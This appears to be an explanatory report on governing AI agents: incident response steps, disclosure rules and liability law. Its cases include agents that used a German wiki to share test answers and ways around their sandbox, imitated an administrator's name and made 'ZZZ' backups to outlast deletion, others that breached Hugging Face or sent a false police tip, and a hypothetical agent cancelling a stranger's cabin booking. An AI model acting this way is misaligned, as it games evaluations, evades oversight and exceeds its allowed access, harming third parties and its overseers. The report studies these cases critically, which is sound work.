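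The current version of IMDA's framework, 1.5, dates from May 2026 and was updated in June. It draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. Its case studies, in which companies describe their own systems, are useful as examples of design but don't show that companies that follow the framework have fewer failures.

In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked basic questions about agent identity, such as whether it should be fixed or change with the agent's task, and how to revoke an agent's keys. It received more than 600 responses. On 27 October, Booth (2026) set out ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its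 access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and the agent should be unable to alter the record of its actions.

NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every tenet, and it has yet to publish its detailed practice guide. IMDA describes one gap, which is that most authorization systems assume a single user with fixed permissions. They don't work well for an agent that serves several employees who are allowed to see different information.

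### Employees who work alongside agents

An agent that serves a whole company may read what employees write to each other. Stability Solutions, a data company in IMDA's case studies, runs 26 agents around the clock and gives them as much information as possible. This lets them warn engineers when a planned upgrade clashes with a marketing event, but a message about sick leave meant for one colleague could also end up in an agent's memory. When Tom connects his mailbox to an agent, he exposes messages from people who never agreed to this.

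The usual safeguard is to let the agent use only what the person asking could open. The consultancy Knovel tested this at City Developments, a Singapore property company, by logging in with restricted accounts and asking indirectly about forbidden subjects. For example, a user with access only to property data asked about a hotel's revenue. Such limits are necessary but not enough, because an agent can quickly search everything a person is allowed to read. A manager may be entitled to read hundreds of team messages but never have time to. With an agent, the manager could ask who had complained about the new rota and get a list of names in seconds. The company should keep health, union and complaints channels away from the agent, and tell staff what it can read.

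Agents may also pass on more information than they need to. In tests by Google and Singapore government agencies, an agent that filled in applications for social assistance included irrelevant personal details in a significant number of cases. Sometimes it treated all the information it had received as required.

An employee who gets an instruction from an agent needs to know whether a manager has approved it. If the refund agent tells a warehouse worker to skip an inspection because complaints are piling up, the worker may reasonably think Priya decided this. IMDA recommends telling people at the point of contact that an agent is writing and what it is authorized to decide, and naming a person who can deal with objections. Employees should be able to question an instruction without the agent recording the question as a refusal to work.

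Decisions about someone's job need firmer limits. Workday, which makes personnel software, tells its own staff that its agents can't decide on hiring or promotion or start a change to a worker's record. X0PA, a recruitment software company, leaves shortlisting and final selection to people and trains them to notice when an agent has misread an unusual career. That training matters because a recruiter who accepts every ranking in effect lets the agent decide.

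Employees who supervise agents may be supervised more closely themselves. IMDA suggests detecting careless approval by measuring how often people reject an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, and by looking for "outlier" employees. As with Claude Code's users, a low rejection rate doesn't prove carelessness. If Ines knew the company was timing her, she could wait before clicking. The measurements would be more useful for finding people with too many requests to review than for ranking staff.

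Agents that write to customers in an employee's name also create confusion about who is responsible. If the refund agent signs its emails "Tom", a customer may call Tom about a promise he has never seen, and colleagues may blame him for it. Microsoft's system for agent identities doesn't fully prevent such confusion. According to TecnoAndroid, it attributes any risky activity to the user when an agent acts on the user's behalf. The agent should sign as the shop's AI assistant, and the customer's file should show what the agent wrote. If the shop wants to use Tom's name, it should ask him first and let him read each message before it goes out.

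## After a failure: undoing the damage and telling those affected

A clear record of what an agent wrote is most useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose the furniture shop's refund agent has emailed some customers the names and addresses of others, and Priya, the agent's owner, learns of it from an angry reply. She has to stop the agent, repair what she can and tell the people affected. The order matters because a hasty repair can destroy the evidence she needs to identify them.

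### Seven steps and how each can fail

1. *Halt the agent.* Priya should stop the program that runs its tool calls, along with any scheduled jobs and other agents it started. It is tempting to have the agent fix its own mistake first, as Bird tried to do, but an agent that has just written to the wrong people may do so again. Nor should she wait until she knows how much went wrong. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July 2026, the day it began reviewing transcripts and found some in which Claude may have reached the internet.
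2. *Withdraw its credentials.* She should disable the agent's account but not delete it, because deleting an account can delete its records. The agent may also have used credentials that nobody gave it, like the token that the PocketOS agent found in an unrelated file. If a key belongs to someone outside the shop, only that person can cancel it, so they need to know at once.
3. *Keep the logs.* Someone should copy the tool calls, the sent emails and the agent's instructions and permissions before anyone restarts or repairs anything. Automatic deletion is a danger here, since companies have taken more than two months to find some incidents.
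4. *Find every system and person touched.* The customer who complained is only one of them. Priya needs a list of everyone who received a wrong email and another of everyone whose address was in one. She should draw both from the logs, not from the agent's own summary.
5. *Undo what can be undone.* The shop can correct its own records, but it can only ask customers to delete an email they have read. If the agent changed something on another company's system, Priya should not go in to tidy it up without the owner's permission. That would be more unauthorized access, and it could erase traces that the owner needs.
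6. *Tell those affected.* The notice should say what the agent did and when, what the shop has put right, what it still doesn't know, and which person will answer questions. The usual failure is to wait for a complete investigation. A short notice on the first day, with a correction later, lets people protect themselves sooner. Publishing too much can also do harm. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, Anthropic left the affected organisations unnamed at their request, to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.
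7. *Correct the mandate or the access.* A new sentence in the mandate won't fix a permission that was too broad. Here the shop could let the agent write only to the customer named on the order it is handling. It should also test the change before giving the agent its full access back. When a model built for long tasks misbehaved inside OpenAI, the company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before it restored limited access, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes.

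A common and easily corrected error in a mandate is to state a restriction as a fact instead of an instruction. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second wording misleads the model if someone has left a connection open.

### The wiki incident

On 24 May 2026, OpenAI's agents began writing to DseWiki, a German-language wiki for software developers that Helmut Leitner runs from Graz, Austria. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). By late June, the agents had left about 17,000 posts there. They used more than 3,700 names across DseWiki and several other sites, and roughly half of the accounts on DseWiki had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".

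OpenAI had given the agents timed tasks that involved looking up facts on the web. The agents were supposed to be able to read web pages but not write to them. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that DseWiki accepted edits through GET requests, so blocking POST requests would not have kept the agents from writing.

The agents used the wiki to pass each other answers and work out which questions would come next. They also shared ways around the restrictions on their test environment. Some created an account with almost the same name as one of the site's administrators, according to *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*.

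One moderator removed the posts. Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki* reports that the moderator noticed the first spam on 2 June and spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one at a time, which took tens of hours in all. On 19 June the agents detected that the pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and created backups with names beginning "ZZZ". Around then the moderator was deleting about 100 pages a day while the agents added about 400. The edits stopped on 22 June, but the clean-up took another five weeks. In early September, according to *Ki-Agenten entdecken deutsches Wiki als Kommunikationskanal*, the site began requiring a password for editing, which closed it to casual contributors after about 25 years of open editing.

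Visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco first appeared on the site on 21 June, browsing as a person would, and the agents stopped the next day. The researchers who later uncovered the episode, led by the Nightingale Collective, infer that OpenAI employees had found the agents and shut them down. OpenAI has not said when it learned of the agents.

### OpenAI's silence and its explanation

The public learned of the incident on 4 September, when the researchers published their findings and Reuters reported them. OpenAI confirmed its role the next day, 76 days after its network addresses had appeared on the wiki. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI had earlier left the incident out of both its 26 August technical report on the Hugging Face breach and its reply, five days later, to a letter from members of Congress. The outside review of the breach covered a period that began on 26 June,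 after the wiki posts had stopped.

*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* reports that some employees who wanted to investigate further met resistance, including from the company's legal advisers. OpenAI said the claim about its legal team was false.

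OpenAI explained that it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question", to be covered in research papers and system cards. Misalignment is behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident because the agents had compromised another company's systems. It saw the wiki posts as behaviour it had already documented.

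The distinction has some basis. Anyone could edit DseWiki, and according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Agenten* (2026), Reuters described similar activity on other sites as not hacking and in some ways "closer to spam". But the distinction concerns how interesting or dangerous the behaviour was to OpenAI, and the moderator had to delete pages either way. A short email in June could have told Leitner who was responsible and that the posts had stopped.

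Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers, doubts that the Hugging Face breach would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident. This is hard to know because an announcement alone would not have changed how OpenAI ran its tests. Still, the attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July, 17 days after the wiki posts stopped, and the agents again used a message board to help each other cheat. A prompt investigation might at least have led someone to look for another message board.

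Outsiders have continued to find affected sites. By 10 September, independent researchers had traced the agents to more than 20 others, including the software registry RubyGems. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including the one at RubyGems, only after others had made them public. On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis and sent its servers millions of requests. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) emphasises that the foundation discovered this itself.

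### The reporting framework

OpenAI published the framework it had promised on 16 September, with reports on six other cases. Any employee can now flag an incident, and safety and alignment staff decide whether to disclose it. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* says each report will describe what happened, any harm and how the company found out.

The deadlines depend on how much investigation a case needs. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), these are particularly cases that involve third parties, and OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have been one. OpenAI could therefore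 take longest to publish the incidents that outsiders most need to hear about.

A complex public report can reasonably take time, but a private notice to the affected site does not have to wait for it. The framework would be stronger if it set a separate deadline for that notice. The framework is also voluntary, and OpenAI alone decides which cases qualify.

### How long discovery and notice took

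| Case | When the agent acted | When the company found out | When those affected found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip in Philadelphia | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October, from Anthropic |
| US visa applications | May and August | Late September | By 9 October, from Anthropic |
| DseWiki | From 24 May | Apparently by 21 June | 2 June, when the moderator saw the posts |

The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, according to Hindustan Times. They also objected that a company's tests could affect city systems without the city's knowledge. Anthropic, which considered the real-world impact minimal, told them it had added a check to future tests.

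Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip and another 9 to tell the police, so telling them as soon as it knew would have shortened the delay by only a ninth. Anthropic has said it monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It began a broad search in July, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach. A household or small firm that never reads its agent's logs might take longer, or never find out unless somebody complains.

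The DseWiki delay was different. The moderator could see the damage from the start but didn't know who was causing it or how to stop it, while OpenAI apparently knew both by 21 June.

### What the rules require

No single rule covers all of these cases. The main ones differ in whom they bind and who receives the report:

| Rule | Who must report | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
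| White House demand of October 2026 | AI companies | Affected parties and the government | Immediately, with no number of days |
| Article 55 of the EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |

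The White House demand came on 9 October, after Anthropic had reported the visa applications and other incidents, in a statement from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of federal officials that President Trump had announced five days earlier. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that the Force said notifying affected parties and repairing the damage was not optional, and that it would not tolerate late reports. Of the three rules, only this one requires companies to tell the people affected.

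It is also the least certain legally. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports that the demand named no way to check compliance and no penalties. A few days earlier, Senator Mark Warner had said that nobody knew what authority the Force's leader would have, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the safety commitments six AI companies signed at the White House in September are also voluntary.

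In the EU, a code of practice that OpenAI has signed adds deadlines to Article 55. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* lists deadlines of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nolan reports a limit of two days for the most severe incidents. A wiki full of unwanted posts fits none of these categories well, though the European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report about DseWiki. The Commission would not say when the report arrived. Even a prompt report would have gone to officials rather than the moderator.

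The code's deadlines start when the provider becomes aware of the incident. If the false police tip had been serious enough to count, a 15-day limit would have expired on 13 October, and Anthropic would have met it 81 days after the tip.

California's law shortens its deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Jones Day's *California Enacts SB 53, Setting New Standards For Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* (2025). But the law counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like the wiki incident. Philadelphia plans to explore further legal protections at the local, state and federal levels, according to FOX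 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website*.

### Ordinary users and the people their agents affect

All three rules are aimed at companies that develop AI. They don't require a person who uses an agent at home, or a shop that uses one for refunds, to report anything. The developer may not know when such an agent fails, especially if the user runs open-source agent software.

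Data-protection law fills part of the gap. If Priya's shop were in the EU, it would have to report the address leak to the data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk. It would also have to tell the customers if the risk to them was high. But this law doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, and many kinds of overreach, such as an unwanted booking, leak no personal data.

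Extending the developers' reporting rules to every user would probably not help much. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident as any event that caused or could have caused harm. Under that definition, ordinary use of agents could produce more reports of minor incidents than any public office could read. Sending a message directly to the person affected takes less effort and is more useful to them.

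None of the three rules would have required Bird to tell the gym member who lost a place. He may not have known who the member was, but he could have asked the gym to pass on a message. It could have said that an AI agent working for him had removed the member from the waiting list, and that he couldn't undo this himself but had asked the gym to.

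## Who answers for what an agent does

The removed member would have learned from a message through the gym what had happened, but not who should make up for it. Bird had not asked for the cancellation, the model's developer presumably knew nothing about the gym, and the server only carried out a request. Some philosophers would say that nobody deserves blame in a case like this.

### The responsibility gap

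Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is about machines that learn. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. A person deserves blame for an event only if they controlled it or could have foreseen it.
2. When a learning machine does something that nobody programmed, no person controlled it or could have foreseen it.
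3. The machine can't deserve blame either.
4. So nobody deserves blame.

Matthias focuses on the second premise. The programmer of a conventional machine writes its rules and can check them. A neural network's behaviour depends on many numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can tell from them what it will do next. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes no one will be responsible for what they do.

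Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the military that the aircraft could choose its own targets, and the officer who sent it into battle did not choose this one, so it may be unfair to blame either. The aircraft chose the target, but it can't suffer, so punishing it would make no sense. Sparrow believes a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

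The conclusion follows from the premises, so critics have to reject one of them. The second premise is weaker than it looks, because people can foresee a kind of event without foreseeing the particular one. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose among sheep is responsible if it bites one, even though they couldn't have predicted which. Foresight also improves with experience. After the incidents of 2026, a company that gives an agent a hard task and an open internet connection can't plausibly say that overreach was unforeseeable, even if it would never have guessed that agents would fill a German wiki.

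The main objection to the first premise is that people can be responsible for an event because of what they did beforehand. People control whether they delegate, and if that choice was careless, they deserve blame for the carelessness, whatever the agent then did. But a user who took sensible precautions and had bad luck doesn't seem blameworthy, so the objection doesn't completely close the responsibility gap.

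Whoever set the agent's access also had some control over the worst it could do. PocketOS's agent could delete the live database because people had created a token that allowed this and left it in a file. This reply works less well when the access came from a flaw nobody knew about, as at the gym.

If a firm profits from an agent, that is a stronger reason to make the firm pay for the agent's mistakes than to blame the firm for them. If a firm saves $50,000 a year by using an agent, it seems unfair for strangers to pay for the agent's errors, even if the firm was careful. American law already treats some dangerous activities this way. For example, a company that blasts rock may have to pay for damage to nearby houses even if it was careful.

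The replies leave a much smaller gap than Matthias described. When everyone has been careful, there may be nobody to blame, but somebody can still owe an explanation and compensation. John Danaher argues in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) that these won't satisfy people who want someone punished, and that they may pick a scapegoat.

### Blame on the nearest worker

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the worker closest to the failure is most likely to take the blame, though they may have had very little control over what happened. She compares the worker to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, because the worker protects the system and the company behind it by absorbing the blame.

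One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Much of the blame went to the operators. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing. Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how common the pattern is, and the operators and pilots did make mistakes.

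In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, but prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver, who police said had been watching a television programme on her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She deserved some of the blame, but arguably not all of it.

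Research from 2026 shows milder versions in ordinary jobs. Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management who regularly used AI to support decisions. As SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes the study, the AI played one of three roles:

- As an *assistant*, it advised a professional, such as a clinician, who made the decision and answered for it.
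- As an *arbiter*, it made the decision itself, such as refusing a loan, and the worker had to explain it.
- As a *manager*, it set a default, such as a work schedule, and anyone who departed from it had to justify doing so.

Workers had the most to answer for and the least control when the AI was an arbiter. One described being "the person sitting in front of the customer", although the system had made the decision. Workers wanted reasons they could pass on, including what the customer could change to get a different answer. They also wanted a way to report facts the system didn't have access to, such as a medical emergency behind a bankruptcy.

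Sixteen interviews can't show how common this is. The researchers picked contrasting cases and spoke only to workers, and because roles differed between industries, the effects of role and industry are hard to separate. The systems supported decisions, whereas an agent would carry them out. That would probably make the worker's position worse, because the agent would already have acted by the time a customer complained.

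Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić found something similar in a multi-year field study of banking, recruitment and biotechnology. According to SmarterArticles, their July 2026 article in Harvard Business Review reports that companies expected workers to defend the AI's decisions. Having to explain these decisions also tended to push workers towards agreeing with the AI, if they no longer learned anything from the conversations.

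These findings complicate the usual advice to name an owner for every agent. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked 29 experts whether governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail, and 72% agreed. The accompanying article recommended naming a person accountable for every decision, but also recommended that developers and the companies using agents share responsibility. Naming a person is much easier than dividing responsibility fairly. An employee who isn't allowed to delay an agent's launch, narrow its access or refuse to defend its decisions should not be its owner.

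### Why an AI system is not a legal agent

In law, too, a person or company is expected to answer for what an AI agent does. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. A legal agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, under their control, and owes them loyalty. A program can't agree to anything and has no money to pay damages.

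A company can sometimes avoid a deal by showing that the employee who made it had no authority to do so and that the other side should have known. It can also escape liability for what an employee did while on personal business. Dickinson Wright argues that a company can't use this second defense for software, because software has no personal business.

Treating software as a tool can also help a company. An employer normally has to pay for its employees' carelessness at work, even if it chose and supervised them well. If an agent is only a tool, that rule doesn't apply directly, so the injured person usually has to show that the company itself was careless or the product was defective.

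Users also lose a protection, because a human agent must put the client's interests first, but the company behind an AI agent doesn't automatically owe its users that duty. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on 21 July 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), would create one. Agents would act "with a duty of loyalty to their user", according to his office's summary (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

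A company that supplies AI can be an agent in the legal sense even though its software can't. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that Workday, whose software screened applications for employers, was liable for discrimination as their agent.

### Contracts an agent makes

An agent can commit its user to a contract without being a legal agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999 that nearly every American state has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, such a program can form a contract with a person, or with another such program even if no one knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. The official commentary explains that the intention needed for a contract comes from programming and using the machine.

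Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a company that tells its agent to buy 10 chairs at $100 each. The agent gets into a loop and buys one chair 1,000 times, so the company has ordered $100,000 worth of chairs instead of $1,000. The company could argue that the seller must have noticed the mistake, since few customers place a thousand orders for one chair. It could also try to recover the money from the agent's provider, but its contract with the provider probably limits how much it can recover.

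Section 10 of UETA lets an individual cancel a mistaken order if the seller's program gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. It covers the individual's own errors, so it may not help a shopper whose agent made the mistake.

Companies also answer for what their systems tell customers. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that he could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. It also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel. When Air Canada refused to pay, Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

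In February 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal rejected what it understood to be the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Dickinson Wright expects American courts to reach the same result. But the decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a customer who relied on false information. It is less useful to a stranger harmed by someone else's agent if the agent told them nothing.

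### Negligence

A stranger would more naturally claim for negligence. Keith (2026) explains in *Panel* that this generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury that the law recognises, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. The claim concerns what people did before and after the agent acted, so nobody has to decide what the agent intended.

American judges sometimes assess precautions with a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

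*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a firm's agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $30,000 loss, so the expected annual loss (*P* × *L*) is $600. If restricting one tool would prevent the loss, failing to do so would be negligent if the restriction cost $200, but not if it cost $5,000. Courts rarely have such precise figures, but the formula shows why cheap access controls matter legally as well as technically.

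The third requirement could defeat many claims about agents. In the United States and England, negligence law generally doesn't compensate people for financial losses that don't result from injury or property damage. Moffatt's claim fell under an exception for careless statements that people rely on. Someone who only lost a reservation would have more difficulty.

### Product liability

Under product liability, the injured person bases a claim on a defect in the product, which in the United States could be an unsafe design or an inadequate warning. Whether software counts as a product there is still unsettled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead, without deciding whether they were justified. The AI LEAD Act would settle the question by classifying AI systems as products, according to *Hawley,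 Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects in their products, even if they took every care, and a contract can't exclude this liability. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free open-source software supplied outside any business. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still cover older ones. If a product is so complex that a defect would be excessively hard to prove, a court can presume one when the injured person shows that it is likely.

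The directive does little about the most common kinds of overreach. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data that they didn't use professionally. They can't claim for purely financial losses or breaches of privacy alone. Someone might have a claim if an agent deleted their family photographs, but would need to rely on another law if it cancelled their holiday. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims involving AI.

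### California's rule and the bills in Congress

Most of the American proposals are not yet law:

| Measure | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Bars the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Classifies AI systems as products | A bill in Congress since September 2025 |
| AI AGENT Act | Requires agents to be loyal to their users | A bill in Congress since July 2026 |
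| AI Agent Accountability Act | Makes developers and operators liable for hacking by agents | Announced on 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Makes it easier for third parties to sue AI developers | Draft from 7 October 2026 |

California's rule bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that no person or company is liable because the AI acted by itself. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The injured person still has to prove their case.

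Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face criminal and civil liability for failing to build reasonable safeguards into an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. The bill would also apply the federal anti-hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop them.

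The bill addresses a problem with existing law. Hacking offences usually require knowledge or intent, and a company may not know what its agent is doing. Panellists quoted by Keith warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. Some laws require only recklessness, however, and by 2026 every leading developer has reason to know that its models can hack, because it tests for this. Most cases against developers would therefore depend on what counts as a reasonable safeguard.

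It is less clear whose recklessness would matter for operators, since an agent can't be reckless in the legal sense. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley on making users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". On that reading, someone who gave an agent sensible limits wouldn't be liable. The bill also covers only hacking, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that sent a false police tip through an ordinary form.

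Hawley argues that the bill would make companies take more care over training because they would have to pay for the damage. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the White House and the industry prefer voluntary commitments. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI rules. Liability also works badly when nobody can identify the responsible company or the company can't pay. Keith's panel discussed compulsory insurance similar to that under the Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents.

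Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, describes the bill as introduced, but Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, says only that the senators announced it. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, attributes the CLAIM Act to Representative Lori Trahan, and Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, calls it draft legislation. According to Dickinson Wright, there was no federal law on agents' liability as of 9 November.

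Any bill that hasn't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), which may help Murphy and Trahan.

Some plaintiffs have sued without waiting for Congress to act. Dickinson Wright describes a lawsuit in which the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws. OpenAI is contesting the suit, citing its technical report and its decision to withhold a model. Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

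### Contract terms that put responsibility on the customer

Developers use their contracts to pass risk on to users. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for all "Actions", which include operating software on the user's behalf. Anthropic offers the service without warranties and limits what it will pay a user to the greater of $100 or the fees from the previous six months. The user also agrees to cover claims against Anthropic that arise from their use of the service.

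Someone who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $120 from Anthropic. But if a stranger sued Anthropic over something Claude had done for that user and won $5,000, Anthropic could, under the terms, ask the user for all of it. A court might refuse to enforce this against a consumer, especially if Anthropic had been at fault, and Anthropic acknowledges in the terms that some places restrict such limits.

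Other developers' terms are similar. Loyal Agents, a project on the duties that agents owe their users, compared the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. All four sets of terms shifted risk to the user, and paying for a subscription made little difference. None expressly denied an agency relationship with the user, but OpenAI's and xAI's business terms did. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

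Contracts and liability laws conflict less than they seem to. A contract can settle how a developer and its customer divide the cost of harm, but it can't take away the rights of someone who never signed it. That person can still sue the developer, which may then try to recover the money from the customer. A small business that agrees to cover the developer's losses could end up paying for a fault in a model it had no way to inspect.

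### An agent that cancels a stranger's booking

An invented case shows how these rules work together. Daniel subscribes to a travel company's AI agent, which runs on another company's model. He writes, "Get me a cabin at the lake on 14 August." Every cabin is full. The agent discovers that the booking site will cancel any reservation whose number it receives, so it cancels Elena's and takes her cabin for Daniel. Elena gets her payment back, but she still loses $480, which includes $180 for a train ticket she can't return and an extra $300 for a hotel.

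The four parties that could owe her something are the user, the company that deployed the agent, the model's maker and the owner of the cabin site:

| Party | What it should do whoever was at fault | Facts that would strengthen a claim against it |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel | Give up the cabin if Elena can still use it | He told the agent to do "whatever it takes", or knew it had done this before |
| Travel company | Stop the agent, tell the cabin owner, and offer Elena her $480 | It let the agent send any request to any site, or ignored earlier complaints |
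| Model maker | Investigate, and warn its other customers | Its tests had shown this behaviour and it told nobody |
| Cabin owner | Restore the booking or find Elena another cabin, and repair the site | It knew that the site didn't check who was cancelling |

Elena's simplest legal claim is probably against the cabin owner, who may have done the least wrong. She had a contract for a cabin and didn't get the cabin. She usually wouldn't have to prove carelessness to show a breach of contract, so she wouldn't need to explain how the agent worked. The owner's terms might limit what she can recover, though. The owner could then pursue the travel company over the agent's use of its site, which would raise the questions about unauthorized access.

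A negligence claim against the travel company would fit better but be harder to win. Suppose the company makes 50,000 bookings a year and one in 10,000 leads to a loss like Elena's. Those five losses would total $2,400 a year. If the company could have prevented them for $1,000 by letting the agent cancel only bookings that the agent itself had made, the company was careless. But Elena's loss is purely financial, so a court might still reject her claim. In California, the company couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own.

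The model maker is further from the harm and could argue that it didn't choose the tools or see the cabin site. That argument would be weaker if the maker had published material saying that the model respected other people's bookings, and stronger if the travel company had removed safeguards the maker supplied. Mayer Brown expects disputes between providers and their customers to depend on this kind of evidence, including the contract, the guardrails, the customer's changes to the agent and the instructions the agent was given.

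Daniel asked for something ordinary and had no reason to expect a theft, so he deserves little or no blame. That doesn't entitle him to keep the cabin, because once he knows how he got it, keeping it would be his own choice. His responsibility would also change if he had built the agent himself from open-source software, since he would then be the deployer as well as the user and would have decided to let it send any request.

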